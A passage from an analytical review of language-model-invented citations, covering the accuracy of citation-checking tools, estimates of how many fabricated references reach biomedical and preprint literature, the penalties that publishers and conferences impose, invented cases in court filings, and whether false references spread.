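| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 31% | 1.0% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 47% | 1.9% |

HalRef flagged real and problematic references about equally often, so its flags carried no information in this test. The other four tools would help someone who already suspects a particular paper, but an editor screening ordinary submissions would get about 50 false alarms for each real problem. The sample is too small to rank the tools precisely, and 26 of the 33 problems came from one document.

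The tools' own papers give little to compare with these results. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a program that searches three indexes and responds within seconds, but Kim's team notes that it came without accuracy figures. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) gives speeds, such as about 15 seconds per paper on a laptop. It also reports that the tool finds the false references already known from one conference, a much easier test than the independent one.

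Developers who publish a new checker often test older ones alongside it. Li's team tested Hallucinator and GPTZero's commercial checker against CiteTracer. *CiteAudit* compares its own new system with GPTZero on its artificial and real sets of references. Kim's team tested its own program, bibtex-updater, which looks up references and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model.

| Tool and test | Tested by | Recall | Real references flagged | Precision | Precision at 1% false |
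|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, PDFs | Li and colleagues | 67.5% | 37.2% | 67.1% | 1.8% |
| GPTZero, artificial errors | *CiteAudit* | 72.4% | 17.4% | 74.4% | 4.0% |
| GPTZero, real manuscripts | *CiteAudit* | 72.4% | 47.0% | 19.9% | 1.5% |
| Hallucinator, BibTeX | Li and colleagues | 24.5% | 3.0% | 90.1% | 7.5% |
| CiteTracer, BibTeX | Its developers | 99.8% | 3.3% | 97.1% | 23% |
| CiteAudit's system, real manuscripts | Its developers | 95.1% | 5.2% | 74.9% | 16% |
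| bibtex-updater with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its developers | 99.0% | 3.7% | 97.0% | 21% |

The developers' own tools did best in every case. This may be partly because these tools are newer and search more thoroughly, but a team also designs its tool around the errors it puts in its test. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their result as an upper bound. Even with these favourable figures, at least three in four flags would be false alarms if 1 percent of references were false.

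Some of the poor results for older tools come from how a test defines a false reference. Hallucinator caught 88 percent of the problems in Badalova and Mayr's test but only 24.5 percent in Li's. It judges references by title and authors, whereas each of Li's false references has one wrong field, often the year, venue or DOI. Only 34 percent have a wrong title or wrong authors, so even a perfect check of those two fields would have caught no more than 34 percent. References that models really invent are usually easier to catch because they tend to have more than one kind of error. In Li's set of false references from rejected conference papers, those that CiteTracer detected had an average of 2.24 kinds of error each.

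Testing on artificial errors can also make a tool look more precise than it is. *CiteAudit* defends its artificial set as realistic because GPTZero caught 72.4 percent of the false references both there and in real manuscripts. But that comparison leaves out the genuine references, and GPTZero wrongly flagged nearly three times as many of those in the real manuscripts as in the artificial set.

GPTZero's own figures suggest a much lower false-alarm rate. Its chief technology officer told Naddaf and Quill that the company had screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026, an AI conference, and flagged 9,000 for manual checking. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-alarm rate would be about 1.3 percent, compared with the 17 to 47 percent that its competitors measured. The company may have used stricter criteria for ICLR, or the competitors may have counted milder warnings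 as flags. The figures don't show how many of the 9,000 references were false or how many false ones the tool missed. According to Kim's team, the conference reported a significant number of false alarms.

*Nature*'s journalists checked results from another commercial tool, Grounded AI's Veracity. The company ran it on more than 4,000 publications from 2025 and ranked them by how suspicious their references were. The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference seemed not to exist. In 22, the flagged references were genuine, often in a style the tool had failed to recognise. The other 13 were unclear, partly because they cited regional journals in languages other than English.

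Veracity was therefore correct about 65 to 78 of the 100 publications. This is encouraging, but these were the cases where its confidence was highest, and a result counts as correct if the publication contains even one invalid reference. The tool also found some risk in a few hundred other publications, which the journalists did not check, so its recall is unknown.

High recall on real cases can also be misleading. CiteTracer detected 97.1 percent of 957 false references from rejected submissions, and AtomGPT's checker detected 94 of the 100 from NeurIPS. But those references were in the test sets because conference organisers or GPTZero had already caught them. Such sets are less likely to include inventions that are hard to detect, so a checker can score well and still miss the ones that earlier checks missed.

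## How many invented references reach publication

When invented references are rare, most of a checker's flags are false alarms, so counting flags across the literature can't show how many inventions reach print. Two teams worked around this problem in 2026, but the rates they found for biomedical papers differ almost twentyfold.

### An estimate from unmatched titles

Zhao and colleagues estimated the total number of invented references without deciding which individual references were invented. They analyzed 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated January 2020 to August 2025. The papers were preprints from arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law), plus a 10 percent sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

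Their software looked for each title in two large indexes and matched 95.1 percent. A language model then removed entries that did not look like academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33 percent, and repairing badly parsed titles cut it to 1.54 percent. Finally, the team searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear record of the work or if several papers cited the same title.

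Many of the unmatched references were real, so the team counted only the increase over the pre-ChatGPT rate as fabricated. If 1.0 percent of references were unmatched then and 1.3 percent are now, the estimated fabrication rate is 0.3 percent.

| Collection | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
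| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The headline figure of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 depends on the trend having continued after August, when the data end. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team must have scaled up its 10 percent sample.

Zhao and colleagues call their estimates "very likely" a lower bound. Some of their rules do make the count too low. They don't count a reference with a real title and invented authors, or one with an invented title that several papers have cited, such as the garbled AugMix title.

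But the background may also have changed. Parsing errors cancel out only if they were as common in 2025 as in 2020, and for 39 percent of arXiv papers the software had to read references from PDFs. İlter, whose PDF errors looked exactly like invented references, had also called his 17 percent a lower bound before he withdrew it. The background would also rise if authors began citing more works that the indexes lack, or if the indexes fell behind on new papers. A rise of 0.27 percentage points would account for the whole PubMed Central estimate. The rate rose in four collections with different subjects and ways of extracting references, so a changed background is unlikely to be the main explanation. Still, the estimate could be wrong in either direction.

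### A count of false PubMed references

Maxim Topaz, who also led the test of 26 models described earlier, became interested in invented references that reach publication after a chatbot added one to a commentary he was polishing. He told Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"), that he had checked the references himself but missed the false one, which a journal editor then questioned.

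His team published its audit as a letter to *The Lancet*, *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). The audit began with 125.6 million references in 2.47 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. The team kept only the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier (the article's number in PubMed). Software fetched the record for each number and compared it with the reference. Other software then removed mismatches caused by parsing errors, and Claude 3.5 Haiku removed those that looked like loose versions of real titles. The team counted a remaining reference as fabricated only if its title did not appear in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar.

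This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023. By 2025 the share had risen to one paper in 458. For 2026, with data only up to mid-February, it was one in 277, about ten times the 2023 level. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose slightly faster, from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

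Three reviewers checked 500 entries and estimated the precision at 91 percent, so about 3,700 of the 4,046 are probably fabricated. The team did not measure recall.

Most affected papers contained only one or two fabricated references. The worst example in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) is a 2025 paper on a urological operation, in which 18 of the 30 references checked were false. Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Reviews have longer reference lists, which could explain some or all of that difference.

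### Why the biomedical rates differ

Over the whole period, Topaz's team judged 0.004 percent of the references it checked to be fabricated. The rate rose steeply, so recent papers allow a fairer comparison with Zhao's rate. In early 2026, Topaz's team found 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers and checked about 39 references per paper, a rate of 0.014 percent. Zhao's rate for PubMed Central was 0.27 percent, about 19 times higher, and it dates from several months earlier. Zhao's team estimates that PubMed Central took in twice as many fabricated references in August 2025 as Topaz's team counted in three years.

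The likeliest reason is the PubMed identifier. Authors seldom type this number. Publishers' or archives' software usually adds it after matching a reference to the index, and an invented paper has no record to match. Topaz's method can catch an invention only if a model made up a number or some software attached the wrong one. (Badalova and Mayr summarise the letter as covering references with a DOI or a PubMed identifier, which would be a much broader group, but the letter specifies PubMed identifiers only.)

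We can roughly check whether this restriction could explain the whole gap by assuming that Zhao's rate is right and considering 10,000 papers of the kind Topaz's team examined.

- They contain about 508,000 references, and 0.27 percent of those, or 1,372, are invented.
- Topaz's method finds about 51 of them, as it did in late 2025.
- The other 1,321 must be among the 115,000 or so references without a PubMed identifier.

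About 1.1 percent of the excluded references would then be invented. That is quite possible, even though Topaz's team describes them as mostly websites, books and reports. Checking 2,000 of them by hand would be a good test of this explanation. The sample should contain about 23 inventions if the explanation and Zhao's rate are both right, and probably none if the excluded references are as reliable as the ones the team checked.

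The filters probably removed some invented references too. The letter's example of a reference to leave out of the count is "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", which refers to a real paper with a longer title on the same subject. Leaving it out seems sensible, but a model that blends real papers can produce titles that look just like this.

Naddaf and Quill's *Nature* analysis of about 4,000 publications gives a third estimate. They checked only the 100 most suspicious and confirmed that 65 cited non-existent work, so at least 1.6 percent of the total are affected. That is about seven times the share that Topaz's team found for 2025. If the 1.6 percent rate holds everywhere, more than 110,000 of that year's 7 million scholarly publications are affected. The sample covers all subjects at five large publishers, so the figure is not purely biomedical.

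Zhao's rate implies about 14 invented references per 100 biomedical papers. If most affected papers contain only one or two, as in Topaz's data, about nine papers in 100 are affected. The figure from *Nature* falls between those of the two audits, and it would be closer to Zhao's if many of the few hundred other publications flagged as risky by the tool also contain invented references. Topaz's count is therefore best treated as a firm minimum, and Zhao's as a rougher estimate of the total.

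### Did language models cause the rise?

Neither team could tell who or what wrote a particular reference. Topaz and colleagues list careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as possible explanations. In 2025, the same two people appeared as authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. That looks like the work of a paper mill, but paper mills can use chatbots too, so the explanations overlap.

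The timing strongly suggests that language models caused the increase. Zhao's unmatched rates were stable for almost three years and then rose in all four collections after ChatGPT came out. Denny and colleagues, who verified each case by hand, saw the same pattern on a much smaller scale in computing education. All 30 hallucinated references they found were in the most recent papers. At the field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

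Zhao's team also used the wording of abstracts to estimate how heavily each arXiv subfield uses language models. Subfields with heavier use had more unmatched references, with a correlation of 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Fields that took up AI quickly might also have more newcomers or weaker checks, but the relationship held between individual papers too. Papers with likely inventions had senior authors who had published less before 2023 than those on similar papers, by 62 percent on arXiv and 27 percent in PubMed Central. Inexperienced authors may rely more on chatbots, though they may also be worse at spotting errors from any source.

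In at least one case, an author has confirmed that an invented reference came from a language model. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned that a dentistry article had cited him for a *Nature* paper he never wrote. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints. A co-author of the article told Naddaf and Quill that the reference was "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion".

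This evidence makes it very likely that language models are the main cause, but it doesn't explain why the steepest rise came in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz's team points to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper. That can't be the whole reason, because invented references in arXiv preprints, which usually appear within days, began rising faster at the same time. Zhao's team suggests that newer AI search tools and research agents, which add references automatically, may be responsible. This seems to conflict with the evidence that search prevents most inventions. A simpler possibility is that people began using models for much more of their writing. The number of published inventions can rise even as models invent a smaller share of their references, if authors take enough additional references from them.

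The rise may be slowing. The rate Topaz measured grew by about 30 percent a quarter on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, but by only 11 percent from then to early 2026. The 2026 data cover only seven weeks, which is too short a period to establish a change. Gubailovsky reports that the newest of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 almost never invent references, but most journal papers written with those models won't appear until 2027.

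### What moderators and reviewers catch

Moderators at arXiv, with help from software, reject some manuscripts before they go online. Zhao's team obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and estimated that, by August 2025, 2.2 percent of the references in rejected manuscripts did not exist, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8 percent of all non-existent references submitted to arXiv were in manuscripts that passed moderation.

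These figures are consistent if rejected manuscripts contained only about 6 percent of all submitted references. At 4.5 times the usual rate of invention, they would contain 21 percent of the invented references. arXiv does not ask its moderators to audit reference lists. They reject manuscripts for other faults, and those manuscripts happen to contain more invented references. The 78.8 percent therefore mostly reflects how few manuscripts arXiv rejects, and is a poor measure of how well a person can spot a false reference.

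To see what journals catch, the team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and estimated that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references were still there. Some of the unmatched references are probably real works that reviewers had no reason to question, which would make journals look worse than they are. But authors may have cut some of the missing 14.7 percent for unrelated reasons, which would have the opposite effect. The least influential tenth of journals had clearly higher rates and the most influential tenth had lower ones, but there was no trend among the journals in between.

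The bioRxiv figure also leaves out preprints that journals rejected, and editors may stop many invented references by rejecting papers. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Joe Shockman, whose company sells the Veracity checker, said it flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in published work. He thinks this means publishers catch a large share. Copy-editing could explain part of the difference, because the checker is less likely to flag a real reference by mistake when its formatting is tidy.

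Reviewers who are looking for invented references still miss many. At the language-processing conference ACL (2026), reviewers spotted many non-existent references, and the organisers rejected the submissions containing them. Before publication, the organisers ran software over the accepted papers and had experts confirm each flag. They found non-existent references in more than 100 of these papers and rejected those too.

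### Penalties and screening

Repositories, conferences and publishers now respond to the same error in very different ways.

| Institution | What can follow from an invented reference |
|---|---|
| arXiv | A one-year ban, after which a peer-reviewed venue must accept the author's papers before arXiv will |
| EMNLP 2026 | Rejection without review, and a bar on all the authors for 2026 and 2027 |
| ICLR 2026 | Rejection without review, as a violation of the conference's code of ethics |
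| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejection, with no resubmission |
| Springer Nature | Withdrawal of the submission |
| Sage, Taylor & Francis | Rejection, or a revision if the conclusions stand and nothing suggests wider misconduct |
| Wiley | A query to the author for minor issues |

The arXiv ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that authors failed to check a model's output, such as invented references or a chatbot's comments left in the text. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that the chair of arXiv's computer science section announced the terms in a thread on X rather than on a formal policy page. The chair also explained them to *Nature*.

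EMNLP, another language-processing conference, has the most thorough screening. GPTZero says that its software checks every reference in every submission and that senior members of the programme committee examine the flags. The conference may reject a paper for any "unverifiable" reference. Real theses, reports and regional journal articles can also be impossible to verify, so a paper could be rejected even if none of its references were invented. When inventions are rare, most flags from current checkers are false alarms, so authors depend heavily on how carefully the committee checks them. ICLR bases its penalty on the broader principle that authors are responsible for whatever a model writes for them. Its organisers told Naddaf and Quill that about 1,000 submissions contained flagged references, but did not say how many they rejected.

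NeurIPS has been less decisive about the 53 accepted papers in which GPTZero found false references. Its board said it was monitoring developments. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the board was unsure what to do.

IOP Publishing now runs Veracity on submissions to all the journals it owns. Another publisher, Frontiers, uses its own tool, which flags possible reference problems in about 5 percent of manuscripts, though Frontiers says not all of these are real problems.

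Corrections after publication are rare. "98.4% of the papers we flagged remain in the literature without correction," Topaz told ThePrint (2026). Journals had corrected or retracted about 45 of the 2,810 papers by the time of the audit. Some of the others were only weeks old, but older papers can also go uncorrected. In November 2025, the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published a paper that cites a non-existent *Nature* article and credits it to a cofounder of Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions. The journal had not updated the paper a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026). Publishers have acted faster in other cases. The dentistry journal corrected its false Cabanac reference about two months after he reported it, and Springer Nature retracted a book on machine learning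 after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers and people representing themselves have also filed documents that cite invented cases. The usual source for numbers is legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database. It listed an estimated 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026, the total had tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026).

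These are counts of court decisions, not of filings or false citations. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation but sometimes another kind of false argument. It also includes some decisions in which the court did not confirm the use of AI. It leaves out inventions that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. Its growth therefore reflects both more false citations and more attention from judges. It can't provide a rate, because nobody knows how many filings courts checked.

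Courts have also begun to change their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a US state rule under which filings must include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers have long had a duty to check their sources, so the rule mainly makes it harder for them to claim ignorance.

### Do published inventions spread?

An invented reference in a published paper can enter the indexes that people and software use to check other references, as the garbled AugMix title did. This seems to be happening more often. Zhao's team found that a growing share of references lead only to Google Scholar entries built from other papers' reference lists, and that this share has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. Some of these entries will describe real but obscure works, which Google Scholar has always listed this way, but those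 alone would not explain the sudden increase.

Zhao's method treats a title as real if several papers have cited it, so if researchers copy invented references from each other's papers, the method will miss more of them each year.

Search tools that cite only retrieved records could also cite invented references if false entries got into the indexes they search. Tay raises this risk but saw no sign of it when he checked 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI tools for finding papers. His checker flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works with faulty records. The sample is too small to rule out that 1 or 2 percent of the tools' references are invented.

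The evidence for an effect on training is much weaker. Zhao and colleagues warn that future models may learn today's invented references because developers train models on the same open-access papers, but they did not test this. In Topaz's test, 26 models almost never reproduced the fabricated references that had reached print, which is some evidence against an effect. However, many of the papers may have come out too late for those models to have trained on them, so later models could still learn the references.

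Models recall works that many texts mention, and a typical invention appears in one reference list, which also suggests that most individual inventions will do little damage. The exceptions are false references that people copy. The garbled AugMix title has 220 citations in Google Scholar, more than most real papers, so a model could easily learn it. A developer could measure the effect by searching its training data for known inventions and testing whether the model reproduces the frequent ones more readily than those that appear once.
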